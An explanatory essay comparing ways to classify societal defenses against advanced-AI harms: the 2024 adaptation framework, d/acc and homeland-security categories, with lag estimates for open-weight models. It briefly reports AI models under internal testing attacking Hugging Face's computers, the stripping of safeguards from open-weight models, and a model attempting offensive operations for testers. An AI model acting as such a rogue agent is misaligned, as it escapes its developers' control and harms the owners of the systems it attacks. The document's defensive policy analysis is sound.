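# Classifying defenses against harms from advanced AI: societal adaptation, defensive acceleration and homeland-security postures

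## Why defenses outside the AI model matter, and how they can be sorted

Advanced AI systems can find flaws in software, write persuasive messages and help with laboratory research, and people can misuse each of these abilities. Some defenses change the AI system itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Others change the world around it. For example, a hospital can install backup power, a company that makes DNA to order can check its orders for dangerous sequences, and a bank can train its staff to recognize fraudulent emails.

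Defenses outside the AI system vary widely, and several groups have tried to classify them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by when they act. Advocates of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, want to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. They sort these technologies by whether they protect physical, biological, cyber or information systems. Homeland-security agencies bring the older categories of prevention, protection and recovery, which they developed for other dangers.

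### What can go wrong

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, since most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and the data. A developer can publish a model's private weights at any time, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes, but nobody can make them private again afterward.

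An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It uses tools, creates files, takes actions on the web and hands tasks to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI on the grounds that "they can act".

People can misuse AI to cause harm intentionally, as when a criminal has a model write hundreds of convincing emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer. AI can also cause harm by accident, as when an employer uses a language model to screen job applications and unintentionally amplifies racial bias. And an agent may do damage while no one controls it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the computers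 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. From here on, "rogue AI agent" means an AI system that pursues tasks in the world outside the control of its developer or user. Such an agent need not be malicious and may have no user.

### Why safeguards on the model are not enough

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying interventions" for measures that change which AI capabilities developers create or who can get hold of them, such as refusal training, filters and limits on access. These measures prevent much harm at its source, but they can fail. Some developers leave safeguards out because they can make the product worse. Other people can remove them. Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, as the University of Waterloo reported in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale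 for harm’* (2026). Model weights can also leak against their owner's wishes. By 2024, RAND, an American research organization, knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of the time had leaked and could not be recalled.

The problem grows with diffusion, the spread of an AI capability to more users and developers. Diffusion happens partly because training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As the price falls, a government that wanted to supervise every developer of a given capability would have to watch ever smaller firms and eventually private citizens.

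The other part is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models sold by a few companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored open-weight models on a common scale and identified when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, while Casper and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. All of these are averages over many skills, so they can't be used to date the arrival of a particular dangerous skill, and laboratories may well have reached the same scores earlier in private. As a rough guide, though, a defender who sees a worrying ability appear in a closed model may have only a few months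 before an open-weight model matches it.

People can download the largest open-weight models, but they need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the most capable ones to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. This somewhat reduces the concern about lone amateurs, but does very little to reduce the concern about organized crime or hostile states.

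Tighter restrictions would block good uses along with bad ones. Removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a vaccine researcher. Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July attack, the company ran its forensic analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to keep the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, within the company. Tse and colleagues list this kind of defensive use among the benefits of openness. They have an interest in the matter because Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, releases open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their claim.

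That leaves a role for societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their diffusion as given. Bernardi and colleagues borrow the idea from climate policy, where a country that cuts emissions still needs flood defenses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, similarly argues that preparation should reinforce efforts to govern the technology, not replace them. In 2026, Casper and colleagues made societal resilience a separate pillar of their research agenda, arguing that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

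*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, offers a more encouraging precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of cars through much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 although the number of cars kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drunk driving contributed to the fall. So did seatbelts and crumple zones, which are changes to the car and so closer to safeguards on an AI model. The precedent suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers, unlike drivers, look for weaknesses in a defense and try again.

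### Attackers and defenders

When an attacker does come back, much depends on the offense–defense balance, which is how hard attacking is compared with defending in a given domain. If the balance shifts toward defense, attacks take more resources or achieve less. For example, *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that programs that write email spam and programs that catch it have evolved together for decades, and neither has made the other obsolete.

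AI can help both attackers and defenders, often with the same tool. A model that finds flaws in software can help owners repair them or intruders exploit them. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Whether this improves security depends on who finds each flaw first and how fast the owner can repair it. The lag between closed and open models matters here because it can give defenders a head start. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders access to the most advanced systems while attackers have only the widely available ones, so that defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

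The balance between offense and defense also differs by domain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds offense has the advantage in biosecurity, with AI likely to increase it, and they consider the overall balance between offensive and defensive AI uncertain. This is a good reason to sort defenses by domain, since anyone choosing among them needs to know which domain is at stake.

### Three questions about a burglary

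Defenses can be sorted by the point in an attack or accident at which they take effect, regardless of when they were installed. They can also be sorted by what they protect. Defenses that take effect at the same point may protect different things, and neither way of sorting necessarily separates defenses that change the target from those that act against the attacker. A burglary illustrates all three distinctions.

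| Measure | When does it act? | What does it protect? | Target or attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong lock | While the burglar is trying the door | The house and its contents | Target |
| Insurance | After the loss | The household's finances | Neither |
| An arrest on the way to the house | Before the break-in | Whatever this burglar would have robbed | Attacker |

The lock is an example of hardening, which makes a target more difficult to harm, whoever attacks it. The householder doesn't need to know who the burglar is, or whether there is one. The arrest is an example of interdiction, which acts against a particular attacker or their means to stop an attack before or while it happens. Impounding the burglar's van is also interdiction. Insurance only makes the loss easier to bear, without strengthening the door or stopping the burglar.

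Arresting a burglar before a break-in is hard to classify. If we sort defenses by what they protect, the arrest has no obvious category, because it protects this house, the neighbors' houses and the jeweler's in the next town at once. If we sort them by when they act, it goes under "before", alongside a sign on the gate warning of a dog. But putting up the sign takes only a hammer and a nail, while the arrest requires police powers, evidence and a correct identification.

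Suppose now that the police catch the burglar a week later. This burglary is over, so the arrest can't interdict it, but it does prevent the burglar's next one and warn others. Bernardi and colleagues count penalties as measures that act before a harmful use, even though penalties come afterward, because their most important effect is on people who have not yet done anything. They draw on a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, where the attacker gives up because the attempt looks too hard, and deterrence by punishment, where the attacker fears what will follow. A visible lock can deter by denial, so even this simplest of the three measures may act at two moments, when a burglar sees it and walks on or when a burglar tries it and fails.

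With AI, the distinction between defenses that act on the attacker and those that protect the target matters in practice. Punishment deters only those who care about being punished, and it is far from clear that a rogue AI agent would. Interdiction requires finding the attacker, and Tse and colleagues warn that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor who runs them or trace misuse back to its source. Hardening a target does not depend on deterring or identifying the attacker. However, each target has to be hardened separately, and an attacker can look for one that is still unprotected.

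### What a classification is for

Sorting defenses is useful if it helps people find gaps, assign duties or direct money. A grid makes gaps easy to see. Bengio and colleagues draw one up for resilience, which they define as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. (Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt to advanced AI, and that is its meaning here unless otherwise noted.) The grid sets groups of risks against those four functions, with examples in every box. For cyberattacks, stronger login checks help systems resist, isolating infected networks helps them absorb the shock, offline backups help them recover, and incident reporting helps them adapt. But a full box can mislead, because the examples come from dangers that did not involve AI, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how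 well most such measures would work against dangers that do.

Classifying defenses also helps assign responsibility, because no single party is responsible for all the measures outside the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, but stockpiling vaccines falls to health ministries, and teaching children how to judge a doubtful video falls to schools. The benefits spread so widely that each party has reason to leave the expense to others. A scheme that shows who is responsible for each measure can make that harder.

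Agreed categories make it possible to track spending, as climate policy shows. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation (quoted by Bernardi and colleagues). Calculating that share required deciding what counts as adaptation. For AI, only scattered figures are available. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded seed grants totaling up to £4 million for safeguarding societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

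These uses suggest three tests for any scheme: whether it has a place for every measure, whether it puts each measure in only one place, and whether it helps people make decisions.

If a classification scheme has no category for a measure, people who plan with the scheme will overlook that measure. Interdiction is the most obvious candidate for omission. If a measure fits several categories, it may be counted twice, and two agencies can each believe that the other is in charge of it. Few schemes will avoid this overlap. Bengio and colleagues say that their four functions often overlap, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a single intervention occasionally acts at several points. Overlap is a serious problem when adding up budgets, but it is nearly harmless when looking for gaps, provided that the scheme clearly shows where it occurs.

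Helping someone decide is the hardest of the three, and even a tidy scheme can fail at it. An alphabetical list, for example, gives every defense exactly one place but doesn't help a minister decide whether to spend a limited budget on stronger locks or more police.

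## The 2024 societal-adaptation framework: avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues published their framework in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. They sort measures by where each one takes effect on the route from a new AI capability to the damage it might cause.

### From a trained model to a loss

The route has five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Developers build a system with some capability, and the capability spreads to more people. Someone then uses it in a way that could do damage. If it does, the first damage is the initial harm, and whatever that leads to is the impact.

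Their worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* applies the framework to spear phishing for financial scams and is the source of the measures in the last three rows below.

| Step | In the example | A measure that acts just before this step, or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing personal emails | Refusal training |
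| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Limits on who can use it |
| Use | A criminal sends the emails | Avoidance: laws that the authorities visibly enforce, better detection of misuse |
| Initial harm | The criminal steals an employee's login details | Defense: better spam filters, public awareness |
| Impact | The victim loses money | Remedy: insurance or compensation |

The measures in the first two rows are capability-modifying interventions, and those in the other three are adaptation. We can tell them apart by asking whether a measure would still work if everyone already had the model. Limits on access would be pointless, but a spam filter would still catch emails and an insurer would still pay claims.

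Some earlier writers used "defense" for roughly everything that Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, the word covers only the period between a potentially harmful use and the first harm. Most of those earlier writers had misuse by bad actors in mind, but the framework also counts honest mistakes and habits that millions of people fall into as harmful uses.

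### Elections, power grids and automated decisions

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three dangers. The first is election manipulation, such as faking a recording of a candidate or tailoring false stories to individual voters. They define the initial harm as voters holding false beliefs about the election that they wouldn't otherwise hold, which covers both a wrong polling date and an invented scandal. The impact is a result that differs from what voters want, or a general loss of trust in elections.

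Governments can help avoid such uses by making election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that a human is behind each new account. Once a fake is circulating, detection tools, labels and records of where an image came from can keep people from believing it. If people believe it anyway, the remedies are an impartial investigation and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun votes, though for reasons unrelated to AI.

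Rerunning the election is only a partial remedy. It lets people vote again but doesn't change what they believe, so it also needs an investigation to establish what was false. Some defenses could also backfire. Bernardi and colleagues warn of a "liar's dividend," where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake if people generally think that nobody can tell the difference. A campaign that teaches voters to doubt what they see might make this easier.

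The second danger is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. States have already carried out such attacks without AI, against electrical grids in Ukrainian cities and nuclear facilities in Iran. Bernardi and colleagues expect that AI could make similar attacks possible for small groups, which may be more willing than states to attack because they fear retaliation less.

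For avoidance, "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" proposes international agreements on tracking and prosecuting cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders. The defenses are AI tools that find and repair software flaws, and networks through which organizations warn one another. The remedies include compensation, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. The prosecution agreements look like the weakest item because the attackers in this case have little fear of retaliation, whereas backup power works whether or not attackers can be deterred.

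The third danger, loss of control to AI decision-makers, doesn't require an attacker. Companies, governments and armed forces hand over more and more decisions because AI seems cheaper or better than people, and each handover may look sensible by itself. The initial harm is that AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can effectively oversee them. This could lead to biased criminal justice, military escalation or, at the extreme, an existential catastrophe.

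Regulators could help avoid this by limiting automation in certain roles until the systems prove trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. Defenses include audits, whistleblower protection and requiring human approval for certain decisions, as a 2023 bill in the US Congress proposed for nuclear launches. As a remedy, government agencies could "bust" harmful AI decision-makers by stripping them of power, much as antitrust agencies undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers.

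People are the attackers in the first two cases, and the third is a gradual slide into dependence. None of the three has an AI system as the attacker, such as a rogue agent breaking into someone's computers.

### What each kind of measure is worth

Bernardi and colleagues describe their framework entirely in words, but the three kinds of adaptation correspond neatly to three quantities. The following formula is an addition to their paper, and the numbers are invented:

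expected loss per year = harmful uses per year × chance of harm per use × impact per harm

Suppose that criminals launch 200 attacks a year on a country's hospitals, that 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is then $20 million a year, from ten successful attacks. Avoidance lowers the number of attacks, defense lowers the share that succeed, and remedy lowers the cost of each success. If the country halves all three, the expected loss falls to 100 × 2.5% × $1 million, or $2.5 million a year, an eighth of the original.

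The first halving saves $10 million, the second $5 million and the third $2.5 million, whatever order the measures come in. The value of a measure therefore depends on what is already in place. If the police, the hospitals' security teams and the insurers each evaluated their own program as if it were the only one, each could claim to save $10 million a year. Together they would claim $30 million, more than the attacks originally cost. If each halving cost $4 million a year, the country should pay for two and skip the third.

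Diffusion affects the number of attacks. If that number doubled every year because more criminals had the tools, one year's growth would cancel the hospitals' gain from each halving.

The formula works with averages, and these can mislead. A 1 percent chance per year of a $2 billion disaster also has an expected cost of $20 million. A modest compensation fund can cope with ten losses of $2 million, but it would be hopeless against the disaster, and no fund can compensate for an existential catastrophe. For the worst outcomes, then, remedy drops out, and avoidance and defense have to do nearly everything. The formula also fits the third of the paper's cases badly, because a gradual handover of decisions has no separate "uses" to count. (An attacker who simply keeps trying needs a different calculation, which belongs with the proposals for stopping a rogue AI.)

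Another complication is that the factors affect each other, mostly through deterrence. An attacker who is in it for the money will go ahead as long as

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of punishment × penalty

Deterrence by denial lowers an attack's chance of success or raises its cost, while deterrence by punishment raises the chance or size of a penalty. For example, a phishing campaign with a 5 percent chance of earning $100,000 brings in $5,000 on average, so it is profitable if it costs $1,000 to run. Filters that cut the chance of success to 0.5 percent reduce the average gain to $500, and a criminal who knows this will give up. The same criminal would also give up if the chance of success stayed at 5 percent but there was a 10 percent chance of a $50,000 fine, since the attempt would then cost $6,000 on average.

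Suppose AI then cuts the cost of the campaign from $1,000 to $50. The better filters no longer deter anyone, because $500 is well above $50, but they still block nine-tenths of what used to get through. The fine is still just large enough to deter. In this example, cheap automation weakens deterrence by denial much faster than deterrence by punishment, but punishment works only if the police can find the criminal.

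Attempts at cyberattacks are getting cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives prices for attacks on a simulated company network. One long run cost about $85 with closed models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry out the whole attack.

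### Where action against an attacker goes

The framework has no separate category for interdiction. Bernardi and colleagues mention several interdiction measures but spread them across the other categories.

The paper lists detecting intruders in critical infrastructure under avoidance, on the grounds that a state could identify and neutralize threats before they do damage. But an intruder who is already inside a power company's network has surely begun a harmful use, so removing the intruder before they cause a blackout should count as defense under the paper's definitions. Classifying it as avoidance makes sense only if the "use" is the final act of sabotage and the break-in is preparation.

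The framework classifies "busting" an AI decision-maker as a remedy because it happens after the initial harm. But removing an AI system from the top of a company does little for the people it has already hurt. It mainly prevents the system from making more bad decisions, which seems closer to avoidance.

Cutting off a user's access to an AI system doesn't count as adaptation, since it changes who has the capability. This division is awkward for a security team, because blocking a criminal's account with an AI company and locking the same criminal out of a victim's network are parts of the same job, but only the second is adaptation. The division does reflect one real difference. As AISI point out, a developer can ban users only while it controls access to the model, which it no longer does after publishing the weights, whereas locking an intruder out of a network works regardless of which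 model the intruder is using.

Prosecution counts as avoidance because it deters attackers. With prosecution included, actions against attackers fall under two of the three kinds of adaptation and also outside them. Someone using the framework to brainstorm would probably think of most of these measures. The framework would be less useful to an official who wants to know which agency may seize a server, and on what evidence, because the relevant measures are scattered across it.

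A measure's category also depends on the choice of initial harm. Bernardi and colleagues count a hospital's backup power as a remedy because the initial harm in their case is the loss of the grid. A hospital manager might instead treat a ventilator stopping as the initial harm, which would make the generator a defense. Similarly, changing a stolen password is a remedy for the theft and a defense against whatever the thief had planned to do with it. This ambiguity is tolerable as long as people write down which initial harm they mean before classifying measures, as Bernardi and colleagues do for each of their cases. Otherwise, two agencies could classify the same generator differently without noticing.

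A company that releases a system in stages gives it to a few users first and widens access later. This changes diffusion, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it as a way to implement adaptation because it gives society more time. Hospitals can use the delay to strengthen their defenses before the attacks begin, though the delay alone doesn't strengthen them. With the invented numbers above, putting off the danger by six months would avoid $10 million in losses. If the hospitals used those months to halve the attackers' chance of success, they would save another $10 million every year afterward.

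The paper also advises giving defenders access to strong AI systems, citing an early essay on d/acc. This too is partly a decision about who has which capability, so in practice adaptation often depends on the interventions it is supposed to complement.

In their third case, losing control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues include among the defenses heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people can't supervise them effectively. This is the strangest entry because it is work on the AI itself. It fits the definition of adaptation, at a stretch, since a system can be made to follow its users' wishes more closely without changing its capabilities. So "adaptation" is not quite the same as "defenses outside the model".

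### The climate analogy and the adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues borrow the term "adaptation" from climate policy, where flood defenses and changes of crop make sense at any given level of emissions. This is why the paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It also proposes a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and checking the results, similar to the one climate planners use.

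The first step in the cycle is to identify, forecast and assess risks. It begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular system could cause harm, like the spear-phishing table above. Before anyone trains a system, reports on computing use can show where new capabilities are likely to appear. Before release, developers and outsiders can test the system for dangerous abilities, and afterward companies can report how people are using it. Incident reports come last and are often hard to interpret, because AI may have played only an indirect part in the harm.

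The second step is to find possible responses and evaluate them. Sometimes a suitable response doesn't exist yet, just as airbags didn't exist when people first worried about car crashes. When one does exist, researchers have to estimate what it costs and how much beneficial activity it would hinder. They can do this with models or trials.

In the third step, institutions carry out the chosen measures and assess how well they work, which leads back to the first step. Bernardi and colleagues expect this step to be the most difficult. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were common knowledge. People have to understand the risk, the responsible bodies need money and expertise, and countries may have to coordinate. As of 2024, the British institute that is now AISI had failed to get access to leading models before their release, reportedly in part because it was difficult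 to coordinate with similar institutes in other countries.

Resilience, in the paper's sense, is a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. A hospital's generator is an example of adaptation, while resilience is the ability to notice that hospitals need generators, pay for them and test them. A country could therefore have many defenses but little resilience if it had built them all against the dangers of the previous decade.

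Bernardi and colleagues give an example of the cycle starting early. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI systems that find software flaws to become widely available.

The climate comparison is weakest on timing. Warming takes decades, and a town planning a sea wall can consult long-range forecasts. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI moves faster, and that its route to harm is often harder to trace than that of greenhouse gases or cigarettes. They also worry about damage that becomes permanent if nobody intervenes in time. So it matters how long one turn of the cycle takes compared with how long a new capability takes to spread.

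### How much time defenders have in 2026

In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues supported their case with the falling cost of training. Their figures for GPT-3 and its imitators are now out of date, and an attacker in 2026 can download a strong model for free instead of training one from scratch. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is now a more useful measure.

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes 29 days that had passed since its release. The model was 64 days behind when its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, published the weights on November 4, 2026. The lag at release is the one that matters to defenders, because it measures how long the capability existed before anyone could download it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175. These few releases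 vary widely and show no steady trend.

Those scores combine many skills, and open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. In AISI's July tests, they lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, it got only as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI suspects it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

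Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's own index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Overall, defenders can expect two to seven months, depending on the skill and the release. That may be enough time to fix a known browser flaw, but it is probably not enough for a hospital to replace its old equipment, so work of that kind has to begin before the threatening capability appears anywhere.

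Developers of open-weight models might buy more time by leaving dangerous skills out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. In the framework, this is a capability-modifying intervention at the first step. People who have the weights can easily undo refusal training, but they can't switch on skills the model never learned. They would have to try to teach it the missing material, which requires enough computing power.

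On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the public still received a far better hacking tool than before. Anyone could also use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test. If the chance of a successful attack fell in proportion to the test score, which nobody has shown, Moonshot's cuts would reduce the hospitals' $20 million loss to about $17.9 million.

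AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports government tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. This puts the lag at about five months, in line with the July estimate. Moonshot's restraint may have kept the lag from shrinking, but it didn't prevent the release of a powerful hacking tool. The US standards agency NIST reported that safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from trying to carry out offensive operations when British and American government testers asked it to.

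This evidence supports the paper's central premise, that dangerous capabilities will spread despite efforts at the source, and shows where adaptation can still help. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before the updated browser reaches users, so anyone who studies it can work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could use this interval to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 now, but Firefox's developers can shorten the interval, which gives attackers less time whichever model they use.

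Some adaptation happens without a plan. In October 2026 researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the response behind the scenes was probably to bring in more people and resources for repairs. Lambert takes reports that emergency responders were strained as a sign of "the system working". Bernardi and colleagues expected some adaptation by default, but doubted it would be enough without foresight and considerable investment. Rushing to repair flaws after they are disclosed is adaptation by default, and it depends on having enough skilled people to call in.

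## Defensive acceleration: physical, biological, cyber and information defense

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build defenses deliberately, before someone finds a dangerous flaw and emergency repairs begin. He named this program d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

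The name "defensive acceleration" plays on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster progress in all technologies. Buterin sympathizes with much of it. His essay's chart of life expectancy shows a century of gains far larger than the drops during both world wars, and he blames overcautious regulators for delays to Covid tests and malaria vaccines. But he doesn't think progress automatically fixes the problems it causes. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because people who worried about the climate spent decades pushing for them. Buterin wants people to choose defensive technologies just as deliberately.

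Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's essay combines ideas "often thought to be in tension". In a 2024 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, the host Rob Wiblin said that both enthusiasts for faster AI and people frightened of AI had praised the essay. Buterin's own estimate of the danger falls between those of the two groups. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at about 10 percent in 2023 and at 8 or 9 percent a year later. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a program for founders of defensive-technology companies, with 12 weeks of living expenses and an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

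### Defense without a ruler

To count as d/acc, a technology must make defending easier relative to attacking without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) explains the program by asking what would happen if people dropped one part of it.

If societies decentralize technology without caring about defense, anyone may cause a catastrophe, and eventually someone offers protection and stays in charge permanently. If they pursue defense through central control, the central authority may be the danger. Buterin's example is Covid, where government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. If they try to stop progress altogether, they lose its benefits, and anyone who continues anyway gets ahead.

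Buterin fears concentrated power at least as much as he fears AI. A company of 500 people can already serve over a hundred million customers, and he worries that similar tools would let a 500-person elite control a country. He also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade for everyone or monopolized by a single group. The group named varied from poll to poll, but delay won all nine. The respondents were not representative of the public, but the result helps explain why his program appealed to both camps, since many people who disagree about AI share a distrust of whoever would be put in charge of it.

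The second condition also rules out some defenses that work. Spam filters are a standard example of defense in the 2024 framework, but email providers fight spam so aggressively that newcomers now find it very hard to run their own mail server. This leaves most email with a few large companies, which Buterin counts as a setback.

### Speeding up one side more than the other

The idea of speeding up some technologies and slowing down others is older than d/acc. People usually trace it to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it differential technological development. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. It starts from climate policy, where governments promoted low-emission technologies ahead of others, and proposes influencing the order in which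 other technologies arrive.

In a summary of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, these might be carbon-capture equipment, a sea wall and a solar farm, respectively. For AI, refusal training is a safety technology and a spam filter is a defensive one, so this division is similar to the one between safeguards on the model and defenses outside it. A less capable model that does one job well could be a substitute. Neither the societal-adaptation framework nor d/acc has a separate category for substitutes.

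The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable". They also think the approach can help late in the diffusion of a harmful technology, which matters for AI models that anyone can already download. They renamed the idea for the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), but kept the advice to delay some technologies and advance others. Buterin's first essay mainly took up the second half of that advice.

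The word "differential" matters because speeding up attack and defense equally isn't enough. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue, in which new flaws arrive and leave when someone deals with them. In this model, if AI makes both attack and defense four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws stays the same. But everything happens faster, so the number of successful attacks per year may still change.

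A simplified version with invented numbers makes this clear. Suppose attackers and defenders race to reach each newly discovered flaw, and defenders work four times as fast as attackers. If the finishing times are random in the simplest way, the share of races that attackers win is

attackers' speed ÷ (attackers' speed + defenders' speed) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 percent

With 100 new flaws a year, attackers exploit 20. If AI quadruples the discovery of flaws and the speed of both sides, attackers still reach 20 percent of the flaws before defenders do, but there are now 400 flaws, so they exploit 80. To get back to 20, defenders would have to cut the attackers' share to 5 percent, which requires working 19 times as fast as the attackers instead of 4 times. Because the attackers are also four times as fast as before, defenders would need to work 19 times as fast as they used to.

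Real software has a limited number of flaws, so discoveries might slow as defenders repair them. Until then, a defender who only keeps pace with attackers can still suffer more break-ins every year.

### Why Buterin connects easy defense with free government

Buterin thinks that good defenses not only reduce losses but also help free and democratic government survive. His main example is Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has kept its independence partly because its mountains are hard to invade. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described societies that lived without a state. In the interview excerpts published as *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he contrasts islands, where people can value trade and openness, with the Eurasian steppe, where people had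 to conquer or be conquered.

The mechanism is plausible. If anyone can attack and nobody can defend, people either fight until the strongest side wins or accept a ruler who promises to protect them. A town that can protect itself needs a protector less and can more easily refuse one.

Buterin's examples are weaker than the mechanism because he picked them to fit. Japan is a group of islands, yet it lived under military rulers for centuries, and North Korea's mountains help protect its dictatorship by making the country harder to invade. Easy defense seems to help whoever is already in charge, free or not. Buterin partly acknowledges this in the later essay, where he wants defense like Switzerland's and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were an excellent defensive technology, but only the lords owned them. The second condition is needed because a defense supports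 freedom only if ordinary people can have it too.

### From atoms and bits to four domains

Buterin derives the domains by dividing technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, then dividing the world of atoms by scale. Large-scale defense is physical, which includes armies but also power lines and food supplies, and small-scale defense is biological.

He divides the defense of bits, or the digital world, into cyber defense and information defense by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is. Preventing theft from an online wallet is cyber defense, because nearly everyone agrees that the thief is in the wrong. If two political camps accuse each other of spreading lies, reasonable people may disagree about which of them is attacking, so tools for that situation are information defense.

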